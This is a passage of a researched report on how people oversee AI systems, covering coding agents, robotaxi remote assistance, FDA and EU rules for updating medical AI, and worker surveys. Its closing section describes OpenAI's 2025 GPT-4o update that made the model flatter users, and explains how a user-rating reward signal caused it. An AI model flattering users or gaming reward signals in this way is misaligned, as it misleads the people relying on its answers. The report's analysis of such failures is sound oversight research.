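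There was no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. These figures would also not reflect a security flaw until someone found it.

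The company gave its engineers unlimited use of the tools, so He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Elsewhere, the link between AI and weaker review is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations involved in AI and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor. A few prolific contributors whose work gets little review could therefore account for the gap.

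Many open-source projects seem to have little outside review to begin with. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. It also found that contributors who owned little of a project's code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents were already ubiquitous in its sample of new projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and had written almost all the code in many of them.

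### From code to finished software

Much of the extra code never becomes a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared how the two developers' work changed over the following weeks.

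Researchers studied three generations of tools: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own. Completion tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by about 40%. Adding the second generation brought the increase to 140%, and adding the third brought it to 180%. The table shows the combined effect of all three at different stages of the work.

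| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, increased by 30%, which is close to Narayanan's rough estimate of a 40% gain per engineer.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both matter equally, a single stage with this elasticity produces

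output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

C is the code that arrives from the previous stage and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If H stays the same, doubling C raises output by 21%, and increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%, which is the most that extra code can add. When that output goes through a second stage of the same kind, the final gain is at most 10%. Even with unlimited code, doubling the output of a single stage requires about 59% more human effort. In the full model, AI also helps at some of the later stages, so the gains don't shrink quite this fast.

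The table alone does not prove that people are the bottleneck. Developers may put more changes into each release, so the count of releases may understate their finished work. They may also use agents for experiments they never meant to publish. But data from four app marketplaces also show more production without more use. The number of new apps rose moderately overall from mid-2025, while total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Neither the table nor the marketplace data cover software that companies build for their own use.

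At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers became overloaded, but the share of changes that developers merged stayed almost the same. The extra code did not pile up because the company let more of it through without human review. Human review limits output only when a firm requires it, and a firm that counts merged changes has a reason not to require it.

### What overseeing an agent consists of

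In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they check an agent's work, which counts of approvals and reviews don't show. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most used agents daily.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions for the agent and listed things it must never delete. They drew up plans with it, broke large jobs into small ones that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves. One developer had learned not to leave an agent alone on a large project, because it would make an important technical choice in one part and a conflicting one hours later.

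The developers interviewed rarely watched the agent work. Most never made a point of reading its account of its reasoning, and those who did usually skimmed it. This is some evidence against Anthropic's view that experienced users replace approvals with active monitoring. But these developers mostly gave agents small, quick jobs, and the interviews took place before the period Anthropic studied. They noticed trouble from signs such as an unusually long run. When they tried to correct an agent mid-task, it often failed to recover, so some preferred to stop it and start again with a better instruction.

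The people using the agent did most of their checking at the end and found it hard. There was a lot of code, and they did not know it as well as if they had written it themselves. After every correction, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else.

So the developers took shortcuts. Some checked the plan and assumed the agent had followed it, and many skimmed the result. When they worked with unfamiliar technology, some trusted the agent because they had no basis for doubting it. One developer had published a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything. But developers who trust the agent with unfamiliar technology are relying on it where they are least able to notice a mistake.

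Another shortcut was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests give an agent an outside check only if somebody wrote them independently. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, which calls for more research on how people work with coding agents, point out that developers rarely write tests before they ask an AI for code. The AI usually writes both, so a misunderstanding of the request can appear in both the code and the test meant to catch it. The developer then has to check the tests as well. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed accepted this and proposed that people take full responsibility for the tests and stop reading the code altogether.

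In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, only 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into the users' commits. Agents later rewrote some of the rest, and users discarded some. The share was 69.9% in "vibe coding" sessions, in which users leave the coding to the agent. Users who don't read code have less reason to discard it, so the higher share doesn't show that the code was better. Each committed line cost about three times as much in vibe coding as in sessions where the person and the agent both wrote code.

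Corrections are also often lost because users don't save them. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, most of whom reviewed the work only after the agent had finished. These users often met the same problems again but rarely saved their corrections for later tasks, so they had to repeat them.

Yan and colleagues built a system that shows an agent's steps as a diagram. A user can go back to the step where the agent went wrong and correct it without losing the earlier work. The system then turns successful corrections into written skills for later tasks. On a standard set of programming problems, the stored skills cut the cost by 15.5% and raised the success rate from 65% to 68%. The gain is small, but it comes from work supervisors already do. The system also gives them one more thing to check, since a mistaken correction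 would become a stored skill.

### Planning decisions that agents make

Agents already do some of the planning. In Anthropic's study of decisions, Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions. When it made more than 80% of them, each instruction led to about 16 actions instead of the usual ten. In the February study, Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans and accept the rest.

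In these cases, the user still makes the final decision, but she chooses from a list the machine drew up or approves a plan it wrote. This is closer to verification than to planning. It requires her to notice when a good option is missing, which is harder than comparing the listed options. A classifier that counts the decision as hers will record no change as her role shrinks from devising plans to approving them.

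Anthropic's account of its own research suggests that agents can take over more than this. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads, and the figure does not show who chose the aims of the research.

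Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made these ratings. A model may give too much credit to the agent that wrote most of the text in a project's records and miss a conversation in which two researchers decided what to do. This bias would raise the figure for both months, so it could not easily explain the whole increase unless the rating model or the records also changed in between. Anthropic also has more reason than most firms to use its own agents and knows better how to use them, so its research is a poor guide to how quickly planning will move to agents at other firms.

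People could check the figure by asking researchers from a random sample of projects to rate who led their project, without seeing the model's ratings. They could also ask who first proposed the question and who decided the answer was good enough. If Claude mostly chose how to answer questions that people had set, its 26% would still consist largely of execution and the choice of approach.

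## Driverless cars and medical devices that change after approval

An office can usually correct a wrong payment, but a driverless taxi or a device that reads medical scans can injure someone before anyone reviews its work. In both fields, people supervise some of the machine's individual actions and also decide whether a new version of its software can be used.

### Advice for a car with no driver

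Operators of driverless taxis employ remote staff who can help when the software's confidence is low. If a lorry is blocking the lane, for example, the taxi stops, sends its camera images to an operations centre and may propose a route around the lorry. An assistant approves that route or suggests another. The taxi then checks the suggestion against its sensor data and can follow, delay or reject it.

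In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this work. All seven replied that their vehicles can drive safely without it. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the specialists who advise Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Some companies also let remote staff move a vehicle. The delays in the table come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report Markey's office wrote about the replies.

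| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay in the connection (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a driving choice | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited advice | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
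| Waymo | Advise, or move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph (never used outside training) | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | At worst 333 |

Markey's office worries that advice could arrive too late. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and points out that no federal standard covers remote advice. But Waymo told the senator that the average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds", including the time the assistant needs to think. At 30 mph a car travels 13 metres every second, so the software has to avoid collisions by itself however fast the connection is. Connection delays matter more when a person is driving remotely, as Tesla's staff sometimes may.

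All seven companies also claim that their software would reject dangerous advice. Markey's office cites a case that casts doubt on this, in which federal investigators found that a Waymo taxi had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. Software can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but it has less basis for rejecting a wrong answer about a scene it can't interpret.

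### How much help the cars need

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one assistant for every 43 vehicles. This ratio is a span of control like the one in Garicano's model, although each assistant supports fewer than 43 moving cars because some of the fleet is always parked or charging.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their vehicles request help, but Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on the amount of help its vehicles get. Waymo has 70 assistants on duty at all times, which adds up to 11,760 hours of work a week, and its fleet provides about 400,000 rides a week. Even if the assistants were never idle, they would average less than two minutes per ride, and some of that time goes to checking whether cars are clean and dealing with the police after collisions. The limit doesn't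 show whether most rides need a few seconds of help or a few rides need a lot.

Waymo argues that the number of requests would mislead people, because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an assistant answers. Markey also asked what share of requests led to human input that changed the car's plan, which would avoid that problem, but Waymo treats this figure as a trade secret too. Waymo reports that requests per mile have fallen considerably but doesn't say by how much.

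A firm also can't use Garicano's formula to work out how many staff it needs when many cars ask for help at once, because the formula uses the average number of referrals. A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 left groups of Waymo taxis stopped at intersections. According to Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*, the sudden rise in requests overwhelmed the company's remote assistance. If 700 cars asked for help at the same moment and each answer took a minute, 70 assistants would need ten minutes to help them all.

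### From one car's problem to a new release

Operators record these requests and use them to improve the software. At Motional, the path an assistant approved and the car's sensor data can together become a training example. After engineers retrain and test the software, the company can install it across the fleet, so one car's difficulty can improve the driving of all the others.

Motional gives some evidence that its software has improved. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by early 2026 only about 6% did. These shares don't show how much the total changed. If all other interactions stayed at ten a day, the total fell from 100 a day to about 11. If the others grew, staff could be as busy as before with different problems.

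Waymo approves each release itself. It reports that it checks in every release cycle that the system works as designed and can refuse unsafe suggestions. US law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no federal regulator has to approve a new version before it drives on public roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, and some states, including California, require a permit.

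Waymo also reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. The comparison is Waymo's own and covers the whole service, including the remote staff. It is weaker evidence about the next release, because many versions of the software drove those miles. The fleet drives about four million miles a week, so a faulty release that caused one extra serious crash every 40 million miles would run for ten weeks on average before the first extra crash. A company therefore has to judge a release mostly by simulations, test drives and minor incidents.

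### A driver who has to watch

In a partly automated car, the software steers and brakes, but the person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and correct the software's mistakes. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" for private cars works this way. The driver can't wait for a request to take over, because the software may not detect its own mistake, so she has to notice it herself, often within seconds.

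Better software makes it harder for drivers to keep watching the road, as Bainbridge's argument predicts. Suppose a driver covers 12,000 miles a year. If the software makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, she has to take over about twice a week, so she has good reason to watch. If it makes one every 10,000 miles, she has to take over about once in ten months, and she is less likely to catch each mistake. Drivers have crashed in such cars while not watching the road.

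Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that Waymo calls the plan to develop driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo sells the alternative, so it has an interest in this argument. Unlike a remote assistant, a driver in the car may be able to prevent a collision. Each time she takes over, she also shows the developers where the software may have made a mistake, although she misses some mistakes and makes some unnecessary corrections.

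### Approving a medical device's future changes

The United States regulates medical devices more strictly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before makers can sell them, and a maker generally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for software that improves through retraining. In 2022, Congress allowed makers to get approval for future changes along with the device itself by submitting a predetermined change control plan.

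FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous version, officials advise makers to list only a few specific changes that they can test. The changes should keep the device within its intended use. The maker also has to state whether people or software will carry out each update, and whether the update will apply everywhere or only at certain sites.

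The second part is the method, which explains how the maker will collect and manage data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update for each change. The maker sets the pass mark before it has a new version to test, so it can't lower the standard after a disappointing result. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the tests reduce those risks.

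Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release an update without a new application if the plan lists the change, the maker followed the planned method, and the new version passed. The maker also records each change. The guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

Suppose a device looks for tumours on chest scans, and its plan lets the maker retrain it on scans from new hospitals. The plan requires a new version to find at least 90% of tumours and correctly clear at least 85% of healthy scans. The maker must also show that the new version performs no worse than the current one on any type of scanner. The maker tests it on patients whose scans were not used in training. The results might look like this, using invented numbers.

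| Test | Current version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found | 364 of 400 (91%) | 376 of 400 (94%) |
| Healthy scans cleared | 870 of 1,000 (87%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |
| Tumours found on the oldest type of scanner | 36 of 40 (90%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

The new version is better overall, but the maker can't release it under the plan. Training on the new hospitals' scans seems to have made it worse on old scanners, much as training on one group of tasks made an agent worse at another in the tests of learning. With only 40 scans, the drop could be due to chance, but the maker has to show that the new version is no worse. The maker could add more scans from old scanners to the training data and try again.

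The FDA gives the example of a system that highlights possible cancers with the help of an imaging drug. Its plan allows faster detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. After retraining, the system processes images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, so the maker can release the new version. If the maker wants to use the system with a different dose of the drug, the maker needs to submit a new application, because the plan doesn't cover doses.

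Fibresolve, a real device that helps to diagnose a lung disease, has been through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original. The maker put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and compared the new version with the previous one for different groups of patients. This comparison can catch a decline that a fixed target would miss. In the invented example, a later version could find only 91% of tumours, down from 94%, and still pass the 90% requirement.

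### Why most devices do not learn in use

The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI. A change control plan lets a maker update a device without a new application, but it doesn't by itself make the device learn from each patient. Plans are optional, and the FDA total includes devices without one, so it doesn't show how many makers use them. *AEGIS* also reports that devices on the market are generally locked, meaning the model stays the same between controlled updates.

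The FDA does not forbid continuous learning. Its previous guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), expressly covers devices whose software updates automatically. In the webinar, officials suggested that makers set boundaries for such updates. Boundaries are harder to set for a chatbot that treats mental illness, because its answers can vary so widely. Guerrieri's *FDA Perspective* (2025) lists open questions about these devices, including how specific a plan can be and how makers would tell users about automatic changes.

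A locked device can also become less accurate when hospitals change their scanners or see different patients. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of harmful events can't capture a gradual decline, because a decline is not itself a reportable event. Hospitals therefore have to keep testing even a device that never changes. When a device does change, its users need to know how. The FDA recommends that the label describe each update and the device's current performance, which could help doctors avoid relying on what they learned about an older version. The maker's tests may measure only the device, however, and the experiment with radiologists showed that a better device does not guarantee better diagnoses.

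### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

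Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It also requires makers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a device misses ten tumours and doctors who see its results catch only four of them. If the maker then retrains the device on the doctors' diagnoses, the other six scans go into the training data as healthy, which teaches the device to repeat its mistakes.

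These duties don't apply yet. The law originally set August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Driverless cars come under separate EU rules for vehicle approval, so Articles 14 and 15 don't bind their makers directly.

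In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies call for. He also argued that requiring a human overseer can make a faulty system seem acceptable and let the institution that chose it avoid responsibility. Some of this criticism also applies to the AI Act. One of its safeguards is overseers' awareness of automation bias, but this is a modest protection because training people about the bias has had mixed results.

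Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a nominal overseer isn't enough. Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gave a doctor five seconds per scan would have trouble showing that it had met these duties. But neither article specifies how many errors overseers have to catch, or requires anyone to measure how many they catch. Green wanted institutions to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a system. Planting errors is one way for a hospital to collect that evidence.

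The Act also has a version of the change control plan. A maker normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but Article 43 exempts changes to a learning system if the maker specified them in advance and included them in the first assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that under current EU rules for medical devices, the cost of repeated assessments often leads makers to sell devices that never change. The reform would add change control plans to those rules too. The paper warns that such plans only help with changes a maker can predict, and that for the most innovative systems this is often impossible.

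### Supervising actions and supervising changes

A remote assistant who gives bad advice affects one car, while a company that approves a bad release affects thousands. But the people who approve a release, unlike a driver, can take weeks, compare the software's answers with known correct ones and repeat a test if the result is unclear. They also don't have to stay alert for a mistake that might come once in ten months.

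Tests of driverless-car software can cover only situations that somebody thought to include. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo was expanding to 15 US cities while its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for. A person still has to help with each one. If the company adds these cases to its tests, the people who approve the next release can check whether the software now handles them.

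This division of work depends on the software staying fixed between releases. An AI agent that stores notes as it works can change after every job. If an invoice system stores ten notes a day, its manager would have to approve ten changes a day. She could limit in advance what a note may change, as the FDA suggests for automatic updates, instead of holding the notes for a scheduled update. For example, the system might learn where a supplier prints its total without approval, but need a person's approval to change a supplier's bank account details.

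## Surveys of workers and firms

In the Boston Consulting Group's survey *AI at Work* (2026), 52% of white-collar staff agreed that AI had increased the time they spend reviewing and correcting its output, and 25% disagreed. In the same survey, 47% agreed that their role had shifted toward managing and directing AI, and 30% disagreed.

Surveys cover many kinds of work that the records of coding agents leave out, but their results depend on who answers and how the questions are worded. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) asked US workers which tasks they would hand over. Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked their answers to their sessions. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about organisations for the consulting firm McKinsey. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) and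 Search Engine Journal describe a study of mental fatigue by BCG and the University of California, Riverside.

| Survey | When | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | January–May 2025 | 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations, from LinkedIn and the crowdsourcing sites Prolific and Upwork |
| Mental fatigue study | January 2026 | 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies, 41% of them leaders |
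| Anthropic | From April 2026 | About 9,700 people from a random sample of Claude users, each with at least five recent sessions |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 4 May–8 June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries, most of them executives or senior managers |
| BCG | Published June 2026 | 11,749 white-collar staff in more than a dozen markets, about two-thirds of them managers or leaders |

Neither consulting firm's report explains how it found its respondents, and BCG's gives results without the exact questions.

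### Time spent on oversight

BCG's figures show that many people do some oversight, but not how much they do. Someone who spends five extra minutes a day correcting AI drafts and someone who now does little else would both agree that their reviewing time has increased. A person who started using AI last year almost has to agree, because she had no AI output to review before.

Two-thirds of BCG's respondents said AI had taken over simpler tasks and left them with complex, high-stakes work, much as Bainbridge described for plant operators. About half of the regular AI users also said AI saves them at least a working day a week. It is unclear whether they subtracted the time they spend reviewing its work. Researchers could settle this by asking people how many hours they spent last week doing a task, checking AI's work on it and correcting that work, and asking the same people again a year later.

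Many people have also taken on this work with little direction. Half of the regular users who had heard of AI agents said their company had no clear guidance on managing teams of people and AI.

### A claim about supervisors that the original does not support

In the Daily Star news article *The future of work is not automation; it is supervision*, Tonmoy reports that AI often gives supervisors more autonomy while tightening control over the people who carry out the work. He cites Ekkehard Ernst of the International Labour Organization and an analysis of 23 OECD countries.

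*Artificial intelligence and the future of work* (Ernst, Berg and Moore, 2024) is a two-page editorial introducing nine papers, two of which the news article merges. Ernst, Berg and Moore did not carry out that analysis themselves. The 23-country study is *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (Georgieff and Hyee, 2022), by two OECD economists. They compared employment growth between 2012 and 2019 with how far each occupation relied on abilities in which AI had made progress, and found no clear link. They studied jobs and working hours, not supervisors' autonomy.

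The claim about supervisors comes from the editorial's summary of *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022), which used a survey of German workers. In their own summary, Niehaus and colleagues report that a substantial part of the automation took over decisions while people still carried them out, which is nearly the opposite. The survey asked about technology that gives workers instructions, such as a scanner that shows a warehouse worker which shelf to visit next. Much of this technology was not purely AI.

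According to the editorial, AI often serves to "increase autonomy of supervisory functions", which may mean that supervision becomes automatic, although Tonmoy took it to mean that human supervisors gain freedom. In the German evidence, the machine makes the decision and the person carries it out, which differs from the division of labour Wiener hoped for.

Whether AI gives workers more control seems to depend on how employers use it. In OECD surveys, most workers said AI gave them more control over the order of their tasks, but one in five said it reduced their autonomy. That share was larger among workers managed by algorithms.

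### Effort, fatigue and enjoyment

In the fatigue study described in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), people whose work with AI needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. High oversight included reading and interpreting text from a language model, as opposed to letting an agent complete administrative tasks. People who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but those who used four or more reported a sharp drop.

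The researchers call the resulting exhaustion "AI brain fry". Axios reports that 14% of the AI users surveyed said they had ever experienced it, a figure that could include people who had only a single brief episode.

The study compared different people at one time, so it can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. Those most at risk were early adopters who used several tools or oversaw several agents, and one of the researchers said many seemed to be high performers. Such people may be tired because their employers give them more work of every kind. It also matters which tasks the AI takes over. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* reports that AI can reduce emotional exhaustion when it replaces repetitive tasks. A clerk might find her job less tiring if software enters the invoices, and more tiring if it drafts letters that she has to check line by line.

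Studies that follow the same people over time would provide better evidence. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study, led by researchers at Berkeley, in which AI increased workloads and led to more burnout at a 200-person US technology firm, but the study covered only that firm.

In BCG's June survey, 67% of regular AI users said they enjoyed work more since adopting AI, and 41% reported more mental strain. People who reported a heavier mental load were more likely to enjoy their work, especially in their first six months of regular use.

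The two consulting firms' surveys differ on who is worst affected. In BCG's survey, 48% of leaders reported more strain, compared with 37% of staff without managerial duties. McKinsey asked people which effects of AI from a list described their experience, and 47% of middle managers and individual staff chose at least one negative effect, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers.

The difference may come from what each firm measured. BCG asked about changes in cognitive load, while McKinsey's list included stress, pressure to take on more work and anxiety about career prospects. A director who likes having more decisions to make would count as strained in BCG's survey but not in McKinsey's. Neither survey's published results show whether people like the oversight itself, since a worker may enjoy her job more because AI writes her reports and still dislike checking them.

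### What workers want to hand over

Shao and colleagues asked workers to suppose that AI could do one of their tasks completely, and to rate how much they wanted it to do the task for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, workers considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether they feared losing their job.

The average answer was above 3, "moderately", for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. Most averages were near the middle, with only 7% of tasks at 4 or more and 6% at 2 or less, so the 46.1% doesn't mean that workers want machines to do nearly half of their work. Each task also had only about eight ratings on average, so a different eight workers could easily have moved a task from just above 3 to just below it. The differences between fields are clearer. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3, and some workers there said they would accept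 help with project management but not with creating content.

The researchers also asked workers how much collaboration with the AI "would be needed" to complete the task effectively. They treat the answers as a measure of how much human involvement workers want, but the question was about how much the task requires. The middle level, which the researchers call an equal partnership, was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations.

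For 47.5% of tasks, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than AI experts did, and for 26.9% they chose the same level. Workers may have wanted to keep control, known about difficulties in their jobs that the experts missed, or underestimated the AI. The survey can't separate these explanations. The experts were judging the systems of early 2025.

People who already use agents may want to oversee them at a few chosen moments. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worries among all 21 were subtle bugs that pass review (13 people) and losing their understanding of the code (12).

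### How many firms use agents

BCG reports that the share of respondents whose organisations had built agents into workflows rose from 13% in 2025 to 30% in 2026. BCG describes this as more than twice as many organisations, but the 2026 figure is a share of 9,923 regular AI users, several of whom may work for the same company. Regular users are also more likely to work where agents are common.

Some respondents may not have known what counts as an agent. Only a third of employees understood how agents work in 2025 (BCG, 2025). In 2026, 52% of respondents still had a limited understanding of what agents are. If more people learn the word "agent" and apply it to chatbots, the share who report using agents will rise without any change in how they work.

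McKinsey reduced this problem by defining agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. It asked "To what extent is your organization using AI agents" for each business function. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Because one function is enough, a bank counts even if only its IT department uses agents widely. Neither survey's adoption figures measure how much people supervise the agents.

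Financial results have changed less. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same share as in 2025, though 80% said AI had improved their own productivity. Productivity can improve without raising earnings if the saved time doesn't lead to more sales or lower costs. In BCG's survey, 66% of regular users without managerial duties said they got little or no guidance on what to do with the time they saved. The 37% figure also rests on respondents' opinions, since few people can isolate AI's effect on a company's earnings.

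### Expectations for the future

In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year. A year later, 14% reported a reduction. Reported reductions also fell short of expectations among the 552 people who answered both surveys. The share who expect a reduction in the coming year has still risen to 39%.

This is good reason to discount forecasts of job cuts, but less reason to discount forecasts of what AI will be able to do, because a firm can keep its staff after AI learns their tasks. Anthropic had people estimate how many of their tasks at work AI could handle without any help, both now and a year later, by choosing one of five bands from "almost none" to "nearly all". Close to six in ten chose a higher band for next year, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

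People in very different occupations expected about the same increase. This might mean that AI will improve evenly across jobs, as Anthropic suggests. Or respondents may be applying a shared general belief about AI's progress to their own work, without knowing much about how fast AI is improving there.

### Where answers and usage records disagree

Claude users say AI could do a larger share of tasks than Anthropic sees people doing with Claude in the same occupations. Part of the gap comes from comparing what AI could do with what people have used Claude for. Few people do every task in their occupation, and heavy AI users were more likely to be in the survey.

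Usage records can also mislead, because they classify tasks rather than people. Managers made up 23% of Anthropic's survey respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. When a manager asks Claude for a small program, the session counts as programming. Someone who looked only at the sessions would therefore underestimate how many managers use AI, and the survey alone might suggest that they use it to manage more than they do.

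Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use in December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers take this as a sign of unmet demand, but those occupations may just employ few people. Checking this would require comparing the 1.26% with their share of the workforce.

The answers about learning are the hardest to interpret. In Anthropic's survey, 68% of respondents said they learn more with AI, and those who delegated more said so about as often as everyone else. But in the experiments on programmers and students, people who let AI do the thinking learned less. Anthropic acknowledges that its data don't rule out a loss of skill, because respondents assessed themselves and may not notice what they have stopped practising.

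### How the choice of respondents changes the results

BCG's finding that 67% of regular users enjoy work more depends partly on how many leaders were in its sample. The share was 77% among leaders, 65% among managers and 57% among other staff. In a company where 5% of regular users were leaders, 10% managers and 85% other staff, the same rates would give an overall share of about 59%.

McKinsey's results depend even more on senior staff. Of the 1,490 people who answered its question about personal experience, 72% were executives or senior managers. They know more about their organisation's plans, but they may also have chosen the AI systems they are judging. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which does not correct for the high proportion of senior staff.

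About 30% of Anthropic's respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. Only 12% of respondents were women, and they delegated whole tasks to Claude less often than men in similar occupations, so a more balanced sample would probably show less delegation. The survey also leaves out people who tried Claude and gave it up, including any who stopped because checking its work took longer than doing the work themselves.

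## Cases in which the feedback or the oversight failed

Few of the people who answered these surveys will have seen oversight of a machine fail with serious consequences. The best evidence on such failures comes from accident investigations and companies' own accounts.

### Ratings that rewarded flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

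OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model sycophantic. OpenAI trained the model to write answers that scored well on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

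Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give the frank answer 6 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total and user ratings for 30%, the frank answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.9. If each counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 7.0, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

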